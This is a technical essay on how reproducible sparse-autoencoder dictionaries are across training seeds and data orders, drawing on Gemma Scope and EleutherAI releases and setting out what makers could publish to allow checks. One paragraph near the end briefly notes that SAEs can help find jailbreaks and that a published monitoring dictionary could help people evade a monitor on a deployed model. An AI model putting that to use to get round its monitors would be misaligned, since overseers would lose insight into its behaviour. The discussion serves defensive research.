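An outsider's score may differ from the published one because the text differs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) evaluated the Gemma Scope SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same distribution as the training text, which was the pretraining data of Google's first Gemma models. Google hasn't released that text. On parts of the Pile, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Passage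 length also affects the score. Reconstruction error starts near zero and rises steeply over the first few tokens, so short passages make an SAE look better than it is.

Listing a latent's top activations requires running the encoder over a large body of text and sorting the results. Rarer latents need more text. If a latent is active on one token in 10 million, a sample of 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of missing it, and the latent will look dead. The strongest activations can also be misleading if the latent responds to something broader at lower strength, so a sample should include weak activations.

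Ablation and steering results can be reproduced most precisely. A second researcher should get the same numbers, up to rounding error, if the first reported the prompts, the edited tokens and the strength of the edit.

Comparisons within the dictionary can reveal near-duplicate latents, groups of latents that are active together, and a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on the word "short". The predictors of recurrence described earlier use some of the same statistics, but checking their predictions requires the other runs.

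A latent's position in the dictionary is sometimes informative. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a Matryoshka loss to train the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, a successor collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. This loss pushes the more important latents to the front of the dictionary, and they found that early latents were active much more often than later ones.

### Questions that the weights leave open

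Examining a latent's top activations or ablating it doesn't show whether another training run would learn it too. A latent that only this run learned can have top activations as clear as those of one that nearly every run would learn, and ablating either gives a repeatable effect.

An outsider also cannot tell from the final weights whether the published SAE was the best of many. Suppose a team trains 20 SAEs with different seeds and publishes the one with the most striking latent. If each run has a 5% chance of producing a latent like that, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An outsider who downloads the published file can confirm what activates the latent and what happens when it is removed, but cannot learn from the file that there were 19 other runs or that they lacked the latent.

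Selecting among training runs matters less for reconstruction scores, which vary little between seeds, than for comparisons between two SAE designs. A reader can check both designs' scores from the weights, but not whether the team tried 50 settings for its own design and two for the baseline. Most releases involve some selection, usually for good reasons. Lieberum and colleagues tested different bandwidths on several layers, then used the best value for every published SAE. The bandwidth is a training setting that affects how JumpReLU thresholds are learned. McDougall and colleagues experimented with BatchTopK SAEs but released only JumpReLU ones. Outsiders can't measure how different the unpublished dictionaries were.

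A third question is where a surprising latent came from. For example, a latent might respond to a particular licence notice because the training text contained that notice thousands of times. Or its random starting direction might have happened to lie close to the notice's activations, and in another run a broader latent for legal text would have covered them.

Measuring how far the latent moved during training, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for their transcoders, requires the initial weights, and counting the notices requires the training text. The final direction is compatible with both histories. Ablation can't distinguish them either, because it shows what the direction does in the language model, not why this dictionary devoted a latent to it.

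### What public releases include

The number of these questions an outsider can answer depends on what the makers published with the weights. The two Gemma collections are among the largest. For comparison, EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, holds the SAEs from Paulo and Belrose's seed experiments. Both work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. "None found" in the table means that a search of the release's paper and pages found no such material.

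| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 with 2B and 9B parameters, some layers of the 27B model | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters | Mainly Pythia-160M |
| Weights | More than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs | JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer, plus models that span several layers | The paper's SAEs, mainly TopK |
| Widths | 16,384 to about 1 million | 16,384 to about 1 million | 768 to 131,072 |
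| Sparsity | Several L0 values for each width | Target L0 of 10 or 100 at every layer; 10, 50 or 150 at four layers | Several values of $k$, including 32 and 128 |
| Seeds | One for the whole collection, according to Paulo and Belrose | Extra seeds for one combination of width and L0; number not stated | Nine at 32,768 latents |
| Training code | Tutorial notebook; original code not found | Tutorial notebook; original code not found | Public library |
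| Data source | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chats based on public prompts | For Pythia, the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile |
| Data order | Can differ between runs; no record found | No record found | Same for every seed |
| Training logs | None found | None found | None found |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None found | None found | None found; some runs include the final optimiser state |

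The tutorial notebooks teach users to train their own JumpReLU SAE. The landing page for the newer collection, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, links to one of these notebooks and to a tool for extracting Gemma's activations. An outsider could use these to train a comparable SAE, but reproducing a published one would also require the original text, its order and the seed.

Of the two Gemma collections, only Gemma Scope 2 lets outsiders measure seed dependence without any training. At four layers of each model, its residual-stream SAEs come in four widths and three target L0 values, and one of these 12 combinations has extra seeds. The paper mentions the extra seeds only in a table note, without specifying the combination or whether the data order also changed. The overlap between seeds may be different at the other 11 combinations, since results on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia suggest that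 it often varies between settings. Another large public collection, for Llama 3.1 8B, has 256 SAEs and transcoders, one for each combination of 32 layers, four types and two widths, so no setting has a second run.

Some of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 also started from others in the collection. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the pretrained version of each model, then continued training them on activations from the instruction-tuned version. They argue that this makes the two dictionaries directly comparable. It does make their latents easier to match, but finding that most latents were the same in both wouldn't show that instruction tuning had left the model's features unchanged, because the second dictionary inherited its latents from the first and might have kept them even if an SAE trained from scratch would have learned others.

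The same problem affects the models that span several layers, which started from latents of single-layer SAEs. The decoder weights of one such model drifted during training, but the average cosine similarity between its initial and final weights stayed fairly high. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the single-layer latents were therefore good approximations of what the larger model needed to learn. Training may instead have settled into a solution near its starting point, as SAEs tend to do. Telling these explanations apart would require a run from random weights.

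An outsider can check a published overlap figure using EleutherAI's repository, which was built for seed comparisons. An early post on EleutherAI's blog reported that two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 53% of them. The later paper reports 42% for what appears to be the same setup, with the same model, layer, width, data and matching rule. The post also reported that adding a third seed cut the share of latents found in only one run to 35%, but the paper reaches that level only with nine seeds. The paper doesn't explain these differences. For seed 3, the repository lists a later upload date for the weights than for the settings file, so EleutherAI may have replaced some of the runs.

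Anyone can now run the matching code on the published weights to see which figure they support. This is manageable at 32,768 latents, but the blog reports that matching 131,072 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

The repository is less useful for studying how latents form, because it has no checkpoints from earlier in each run. Some runs include the optimiser state, which would help someone continue training them.

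Some much smaller releases document their training better than the Gemma collections do. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, published by the Hugging Face user juiceb0xc0de, contains one SAE for each of the 30 layers of a small language model, along with the learning rate, batch size, stopping rule, seed and a link to logs of every training step. Readers could use the logs to check whether a run was still improving when it stopped, which they can't do with the final weights alone. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* names its training data and links to its training code, but its makers removed the optimiser state from the checkpoints before publishing them, so users can run the SAEs but can't resume their training.

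### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues report that they initialised their SAEs by drawing each decoder direction at random, scaling it to length one, copying it into the encoder, and setting every threshold to 0.001. They don't mention a seed in their account of the training, so outsiders know about the shared seed only from Paulo and Belrose's paper.

Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match SAE features between adjacent layers. Lieberum and colleagues had listed as an open problem whether some features persist from layer to layer and could be matched up. Paulo and Belrose called the matches into question, but they didn't retrain any of the SAEs to test whether the shared seed produced the good matches.

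The residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries at every layer, so all residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 latents have weight matrices of the same size. If they are initialized with the same seed, they start with the same random weights. For example, latent 500 on layer 12 and latent 500 on layer 13 start with identical encoder rows and decoder columns.

The two latents are also trained on similar activations, because each layer usually adds only a small amount to the residual stream. Training therefore pushes them in much the same direction. If the data strongly favour one direction, this does no harm, because independent runs would have learned it too. If the data don't determine the direction, both latents will tend to learn the same arbitrary one.

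Suppose the activations at both layers follow the circle example. If both SAEs start from the same three evenly spaced directions, the loss doesn't favor rotating them, and all three latents match perfectly. With independent rotations, they match about 76% of the time. The model is the same in both cases, so the extra matches come entirely from the shared seed.

A latent can also keep part of its starting direction. Suppose two latents start in the same direction, and their final directions each have a cosine of $a$ with it but are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between the final directions is then $a^2$. For $a=0.48$, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, this gives 0.23. That is far below 0.7 but well above the roughly 0.09 that the best of 16,384 random directions would reach in 2,304 dimensions. Hungarian matching would therefore tend to pair latents with the same index even if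 they had learned different things. The shared start alone would bring a pair above a cutoff of 0.7 only if $a$ were at least 0.84.

The leftover trace is probably smaller in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs with 16,384 latents trained for nearly a million steps (4 billion tokens in batches of 4,096), compared with 15,000 steps for those transcoders. Any inflation of the match rate at 0.7 is more likely to come from latents settling on the same arbitrary choice than from this trace.

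Lieberum and colleagues note that the runs didn't necessarily see the same data, or see it in the same order, because several training jobs drew activations from a shared server and a job that was slower or had crashed could fall behind. The usual seed study does the reverse, varying the start and keeping the data fixed. The differences in data should weaken the effect of the shared start but needn't remove it. Some of Ghosh and colleagues' latents, for example, kept the same index in a run on 100 times as much data.

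The problem also affects comparisons within a layer. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the residual-stream SAEs of the 2B model, has five SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 16. Their average L0 values are 21, 38, 69, 128 and 244. These SAEs also began from the same weights, so their overlap will probably make the dictionary look less sensitive to sparsity than it is.

Comparisons between widths are harder to judge because two matrices of different sizes may or may not share random numbers, depending on how the software fills them. Findings about a single dictionary, such as the absorption that Chanin and colleagues reported, aren't affected because they don't rely on matches between dictionaries.

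A shared start can leave evidence in the final weights. An outsider could look for it by taking two SAEs of the same width on adjacent layers, averaging the cosines between decoder columns with the same number, and repeating the calculation after shuffling the numbers in one SAE. If the runs started independently, the two averages should be almost equal. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02 in size, so an average over 16,384 pairs would typically be off by less than 0.0002. Even an average cosine of 0.01 left by a shared start would be easy to see. Another test is to count the latents whose nearest neighbour in the other SAE has the same number. Independent runs would give about one in the whole dictionary.

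This test would also be worth running on Gemma Scope 2, which reports largely keeping the earlier training method but doesn't state whether the SAEs share a seed. The Matryoshka loss complicates the test slightly, because its ordering could make latents with the same index more alike even in independent runs, so the shuffle should swap only latents with similar indices. The SAEs for the small SmolLM2 model need the same check, since their page lists a seed of 0 once for all 30 layers. Whether they began with the same weights depends on whether the code reset the random number generator before each layer.

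You can detect that two SAEs share an initialization without knowing how many matches it created. Discarding every match between latents with the same index would also remove features that really persist from one layer to the next, because these are also likely to keep their index when both SAEs start alike. Training one new SAE on layer 13 with a fresh seed and matching it against the published layer 12 SAE would separate the two. Any drop in the match rate would be an estimate of how much the published weights overstate the agreement between layers, although a second fresh seed would be needed to see how much that estimate varies between runs.

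## What to release besides the final weights, and what it costs

The makers of an SAE could settle most of the questions that its final weights leave open by publishing a few more files. Weights from runs with other seeds show which latents recur. Training code lets others repeat the run, and the hyperparameter sweep results show how the makers chose it. For a small dictionary, all of these files fit in a few gigabytes. Stored activations take up thousands of times more space, but good substitutes are usually available if the language model is open.

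### Extra seeds

Suppose a latent reappears in any one further run with probability $p$. The chance that it reappears in all of $N$ further runs is $p^N$. If it does, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this would have happened only 5% of the time:

$$p^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/N}$$

For three runs the lower bound is 0.37, so a latent that appeared in all three might still appear in fewer than half of runs overall. By the same reasoning, the upper bound for a latent that appeared in none of $N$ runs is $1-0.05^{1/N}$.

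| Further runs | Lower bound if the latent is in all of them | Upper bound if it is in none | Latents in all of them that aren't stable, for a dictionary like GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 5% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.1% |

The estimates in the last column are less pessimistic because they use the overall proportions from the 96 GPT-2 runs, in which about 52% of latents were stable and 38% fell between stable and unstable. These estimates assume that stable latents always reappear and that the middle group's probabilities of reappearing are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.95. On those assumptions, three further runs are a decent way to screen a whole dictionary, although they provide little evidence about any one latent. In a dictionary with few stable latents, a larger share of the latents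 that passed the screen would be bad.

If a latent is missing from one of ten further runs, the lower bound on its probability of reappearing falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Gerasimov and colleagues used 95 comparison runs and call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 91 of them, but the lower bound for 91 is only about 0.91. A lower bound of 0.95 would require 94.

These bounds come from the binomial distribution, so they require each further run to be an independent draw from the same process. Runs with different initial weights and a shared data order meet this condition when $p$ is the chance that new initial weights lead to the latent, given this data in this order. They don't meet it for the broader chance that another team would find the latent.

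Suppose a latent forms under half of all data orders and never under the other half, whatever the initial weights. Another team using its own data order has a 50% chance of finding it. But if the published run happened to use a favorable order and ten further runs reused that order, all ten would contain the latent, and the formula would give a lower bound of 0.74 on the other team's chance. If each of the ten runs had used its own order, the probability of all ten containing the latent would have been less than one in a thousand.

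A run that starts from another run's trained weights also breaks the assumption, because it isn't a fresh draw. The bound also fails if the makers drop further runs that look bad, or if a researcher picks the latent because it reappeared. Makers should therefore publish every further run, along with any rule they set beforehand for excluding failed ones.

Extra seeds mainly require more compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for one of their wider SAEs, which has about 131,000 latents. At that speed, a run on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, and ten more seeds would take about ten days on the same chips. Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 SAEs, so ten more runs using the average amount of compute would add about half a percent to the total.

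Running the language model takes compute beyond that needed to train the SAEs, but several SAEs can share one run if they train side by side on the same stream of activations. However, the arrangement that uses the least compute also gives every SAE the same data order. Giving each SAE its own buffer and random draws from the stream would vary the order locally, but all the SAEs would still train on the same text at roughly the same point in training.

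Makers who can't train further runs can use a single-run predictor, like the one from Lim and colleagues, to rank latents by how likely they are to recur. Those who train further runs but can't host the weights could publish each latent's reappearance count, which takes a few tens of kilobytes, but users would then have to use the makers' matching rule and cutoff. Releasing only the decoders would let users apply their own rule. At 16 bits per number, the decoders take about 75 megabytes per run for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 latents.

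No practical number of seeds will give a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs and still found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one run.

### Training code

Written descriptions of training runs nearly always omit choices that affect the dictionary. The table lists the settings a second team would have to fix, with examples of how much published recipes differ.

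| Setting | What to record | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Seed, distribution and scaling of the weights, and whether the code resets the random number generator for each run | Lim and colleagues list their three main seeds: 42, 256 and 1024 |
| Data order | Version of the dataset, order of the documents, and where an interrupted run restarted | One set of runs by Lim and colleagues stopped at 500 million tokens and restarted from the beginning of the data |
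| Buffer sampling | Size of the buffer, number of vectors per draw, and when it refills | Gerasimov and colleagues draw 8,192 vectors from 262,144; Lieberum and colleagues shuffle in groups of about a million |
| Number format | Precision of the language model, the stored activations and the SAE | Ghosh and colleagues run Pythia at 32 bits, and Gemma and Qwen in a 16-bit format; Lieberum and colleagues use 32 bits throughout |
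| Token filtering | Which special tokens to drop, any limit on activation length, and the length of the passages | Ghosh and colleagues drop the marker that opens a text; Lim and colleagues keep the first position |
| Dead-latent revival | When a latent counts as dead, and how training revives it | Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead after more than 20 batches without activity |
| Schedules | How the learning rate and sparsity penalty change during training | The sparsity penalty ramps up over 5,000 steps for Ghosh and colleagues, 10,000 for Lieberum and colleagues and 50,000 for McDougall and colleagues |

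Some of these details, such as token filtering, matter more than they seem to. In GPT-2, the first position's activation vector is 34 times as long as the median, so its squared length is about 1,150 times as large. In a passage of 128 tokens, that one vector has about nine times the squared length of all the others combined, so an SAE trained with squared error will be optimized in large part to reconstruct it. Ghosh and colleagues also drop any activation more than ten times as long as a reference length. If the reference is close to the median, this rule would remove the first position in GPT-2 but keep it in Pythia-70M, where its vector is only nine times as long as the median.

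The rule for dead latents can misclassify latents that respond to rare features. It counts a latent as dead after twenty batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens, without activity. A latent that correctly responds to something found once in a million tokens would be inactive for that long about 85% of the time, so training would usually treat it as dead and push it towards whatever the SAE is currently reconstructing badly.

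Even with every setting fixed, a rerun may not return the same weights, because rounding errors can differ between runs. The infrastructure can also add randomness that no seed controls. In Gemma Scope, the order of each job's data depended on which machines were slow or crashed. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth this randomness, and it probably was. A log of the batch numbers that each job received would have recorded the order, using about two million numbers, or 16 megabytes, for 8 billion tokens.

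An outsider therefore needs a better test of a reproduction than whether the files are identical, such as training two runs with the published seed and comparing all three dictionaries. If the two new runs share 98% of their latents with each other but only 80% with the published one, the published recipe is incomplete. If all three agree about equally well, the remaining differences are probably numerical noise. Publishing the initial weights and the loss over the first few hundred steps would help show where a rerun departs from the original. If the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, the initial weights take half the space of a trained dictionary.

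Releasing code takes little compute but a fair amount of labour. The code behind Gemma Scope relied on a separate in-house interpretability library, so releasing it would have meant separating the two or including both. It takes less work to train with a public library from the start and publish its exact version and the configuration file. Paulo and Belrose trained with a public library, as did Ghosh and colleagues, who also link to their code. Readers can check that code for details the paper leaves unclear, such as how many optimisation steps the small-data runs took.

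Everyone who uses shared code also inherits its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the assumptions of the training and evaluation framework they used. A latent produced by a bug will recur under every seed, and only someone who writes their own implementation is likely to notice.

### Activation caches

At each token, a residual-stream activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per entry, that is 4,608 bytes per token, so a billion tokens take 4.6 terabytes. The text itself is tiny by comparison. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so each identifier fits easily in four bytes, and a billion of them take 4 gigabytes. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, like the Neuronpedia example on layer 12, has an encoder and a decoder of the same size:

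$$2\times16{,}384\times2{,}304\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx0.30\ \text{GB}$$

| What to store | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations for a billion tokens, 32 bits per entry | 9.2 TB |
| Activations for a billion tokens, 16 bits per entry | 4.6 TB |
| SAE codes for a billion tokens, 64 active latents each | 256 GB |
| Token identifiers for a billion tokens | 4 GB |
| One dictionary, 32 bits per weight | 0.3 GB |

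The third row stores each active latent's number and strength in two bytes apiece.

Actual projects are far larger because they cover many layers and train on more text. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 110 terabytes to store 32-bit activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site. The whole collection took roughly 22,000 terabytes. Its successor took about 110,000 terabytes, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

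Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations because doing so was cheaper. They estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They also wanted to vary the sparsity and retrain SAEs from the same files whenever they liked. They note that generating activations on the fly makes more sense for a team that is short of disk space or knows exactly which settings it wants. The latter applies to anyone repeating a published run, since the settings are already fixed.

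A public cache also has to last much longer than a private one. At a steady price, it would take 100 to 1,000 days for storage to cost as much as regenerating the cache once, or longer if the saving is larger than tenfold. The cache would pay for itself only if several people used it. Each would first have to download it, which takes about ten hours for 4.6 terabytes on a one-gigabit connection.

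Online training avoids the cache. Ghosh and colleagues generate activations during training and keep only a rolling buffer of them. A buffer of 262,144 vectors from Gemma 2 2B takes about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits, about 0.03% of the cache for a billion tokens, and nobody needs to archive it. To repeat such a run, an outsider needs the language model, the text in the same order, the buffer's seed, and the language model's number format and batch size, which can both change the rounding.

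If the model is open and the text can be shared, publishing the token identifiers is nearly as useful as publishing an activation cache, and takes about a thousandth of the space. This matters especially for SAEs trained on chats. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public datasets but generated the responses with Gemma models. Because those responses were randomly sampled, the public prompts aren't enough to reconstruct the training data. Saving the generated tokens would fix this.

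A cache of activations is still necessary when the language model is private, because outsiders can't generate the activations themselves, and when an auditor wants to rule out numerical differences between machines. A cache could in principle replace text that the makers can't share, but this is a weak workaround because someone could recover much of the text from the activations.

A sensible compromise is to cache activations for a small evaluation sample. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, which come to about 2.1 million tokens, or 9.7 gigabytes of Gemma 2 2B activations at 16 bits. With these, outsiders can repeat the published scores on identical inputs and match latents across runs by the tokens on which they activate. The activations should be stored in their original order with their tokens, because shuffled vectors can't be traced back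 to their text. The SAE codes for the same sample are a smaller alternative, at about half a gigabyte per run.

### Sweeps

Choosing the best setting from a sweep tends to overstate its overlap between seeds, and extra seeds alone don't solve this. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true overlap of 0.60, and its measurements have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The best of 20 measurements lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting will show an overlap of about 0.64. Even if the team reports this result honestly, the extra 0.04 will, on average, vanish when someone else trains with that setting.

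To fix this, the team can choose the setting from the sweep, then retrain it with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. The team also needs to choose the published run without regard to its results, most simply by naming its seed in advance and releasing that run whatever its scores. If the team instead releases the seed whose latents recur most, the reappearance counts will make its latents look more reproducible than they are.

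Publishing the results of the sweep takes almost no extra work, since the runs are already done. One row per run is enough, listing its settings, seed, L0, explained variance, share of dead latents, overlap with other runs if measured, and the reason for any exclusion. Readers can then see whether the published dictionary is typical of runs with similar settings or the best of a group that varies widely. Failed runs are worth including because they show whether a setting works reliably or collapses under, say, two seeds out of five.

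The weights of the other dictionaries in the sweep are also worth publishing, because the sweep's scores can't show whether the latents changed between runs. A full sweep of 50 dictionaries at the size above takes about 15 gigabytes. If that is too much, the most useful ones to release are the runner-up and the runs next to the chosen one in width and sparsity. Users also need several seeds at each of those settings to separate the effect of the setting from that of the seed.

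Existing releases already do parts of this. Ghosh and colleagues report benchmark scores for each sparsity setting they trained, including six strengths of the L1 penalty at two widths, rather than only for a favourite. McDougall and colleagues trained each of their transcoders with and without a direct linear path from input to output and released both versions, so anyone can check their report that the path improves reconstruction. Releases tend to omit the runs from before the main sweep, when a team settles on things like the learning rate.

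### Earlier multi-seed releases of language models

Researchers who study whole language models encountered seed dependence earlier, and two groups responded by releasing models trained with many different seeds. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues published 25 versions of BERT-Base, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, varying the initial weights and the order of the training data. They also released checkpoints from during training for five of the versions. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, added nine new seeds for each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, also with checkpoints.

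A dictionary of the size above has about 75 million weights, fewer than BERT-Base, so hosting 25 of them would be no harder than hosting the 25 models MultiBERTs released five years ago. If one copy is the reference and a latent is found in all 24 others, its lower bound would be 0.88. With only nine others, as in PolyPythias, the bound would be 0.72.

The comparison is imperfect because people mostly use MultiBERTs to ask whether a score or a behaviour holds across training runs. That question doesn't require matching latents, and a handful of runs is often enough to answer it. Claims about individual latents need more runs for the same confidence. But MultiBERTs has a better design than most SAE seed studies in one respect, because it varies the data order together with the initial weights.

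### Objections

**Compute** is a serious objection to training extra seeds for large collections. Training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and a second seed for every SAE would add a lot more, even with the activations already on disk. Makers of such collections have to choose between a second run at many settings, which gives the average overlap at each, and many runs at one setting, which shows which of its latents recur. McDougall and colleagues chose extra seeds at a single combination of width and L0 for each group of SAEs they selected. That is a reasonable use of limited compute if people use that combination. For users who rely on particular latents, extra seeds are most useful for the dictionary that the makers recommend as a default.

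Compute is less of an obstacle for smaller projects. Brzozowski and Chung reported that training their SAEs on 50 million tokens took 13 minutes on one H100. At that speed, a run on a billion tokens takes a little over four hours. Training will take longer with wider dictionaries or larger language models.

**Storage.** The objection holds for full activation caches and for almost nothing else on the list.

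**Licences.** Gemma Scope's weights have a permissive licence that allows reuse with attribution, while the Gemma 2 models have custom terms. The training text is Google's and is private. Developers in this position can't publish token identifiers, because these can be decoded back into the text, and it's unclear whose terms would govern a cache made from both the model and the text. They can still publish extra seeds, the sweep's results and the code. They could also train one more dictionary on public text and match it against the others. If the overlap were much lower than between seeds, users would know that the private text had shaped the dictionary. Public text is already good enough for browsing, and Neuronpedia lists a version of the Pile labelled "uncopyrighted" as the dataset for its Gemma Scope page.

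SAEs can help people make a model misbehave. Lieberum and colleagues hope SAEs will be used to find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, because defenders need to find them too. The risk of misuse bears on whether to publish the first dictionary. After that, releasing dictionaries from more seeds probably helps attackers little, since an attacker needs only one latent that works, but it helps researchers a lot in checking whether that latent is an accident of the seed.

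A cache of activations from real conversations may expose private text, and a cache from a closed model gives outsiders a view of its internals that they wouldn't otherwise have. A developer that uses a dictionary to monitor a deployed model might worry that publishing it would help people evade the monitor. The developer could keep that dictionary private and publish others trained with the same recipe. Outsiders could then measure how repeatable the recipe is, though they couldn't check the latents that the monitor relies on.

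### Two packages

The table lists the costs of the smallest useful package and a fuller one for a dictionary with 16,384 latents, trained on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B over a billion tokens.

| Item | Smallest useful package | Fuller package |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at the published setting | The published run and 3 more, each with its own initial weights and data order (1.2 GB) | The published run and 10 more (3.3 GB) |
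| Runs that isolate one cause | None | 3 that share the published run's data order, 3 that share its initial weights, and 3 seeds at each of 4 nearby settings (5.4 GB) |
| Recipe | Code version, configuration file and all seeds | The same, plus software versions, a log of the batch order and the loss at every step |
| Text | Name and version of the dataset, and the order of its documents | All token identifiers (4 GB) |
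| Checkpoints | None | Initial weights and 9 later checkpoints for two of the runs (6 GB) |
| Activations | None | An evaluation sample of 2.1 million tokens (9.7 GB) |
| Sweep | One row of results for every run, and the rule for choosing among them | The same, plus the weights of 50 runs (15 GB) |
| Total storage | About 1.2 GB | About 44 GB |
| Extra training runs | 3 | 28 |

Even the fuller package takes up less than 1% as much space as a 16-bit cache of the training activations. At four hours a run, the extra training would take about 13 hours on one H100 for the smallest package and five days for the fuller one.

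With the smallest package, a user can screen the dictionary for latents that recur, test a finding in three other dictionaries and see whether the makers picked the published run from many. Makers who can't share their training text can still provide nearly all of this package. Three other dictionaries can't support a strong claim about any one latent, because even if it recurs in all three, the lower bound on its recurrence rate is only 0.37. The fuller package raises that bound to 0.74 and lets outsiders separate the effects of initial weights, data order and settings. They can also attempt a reproduction and, if it fails, find the step that went wrong.
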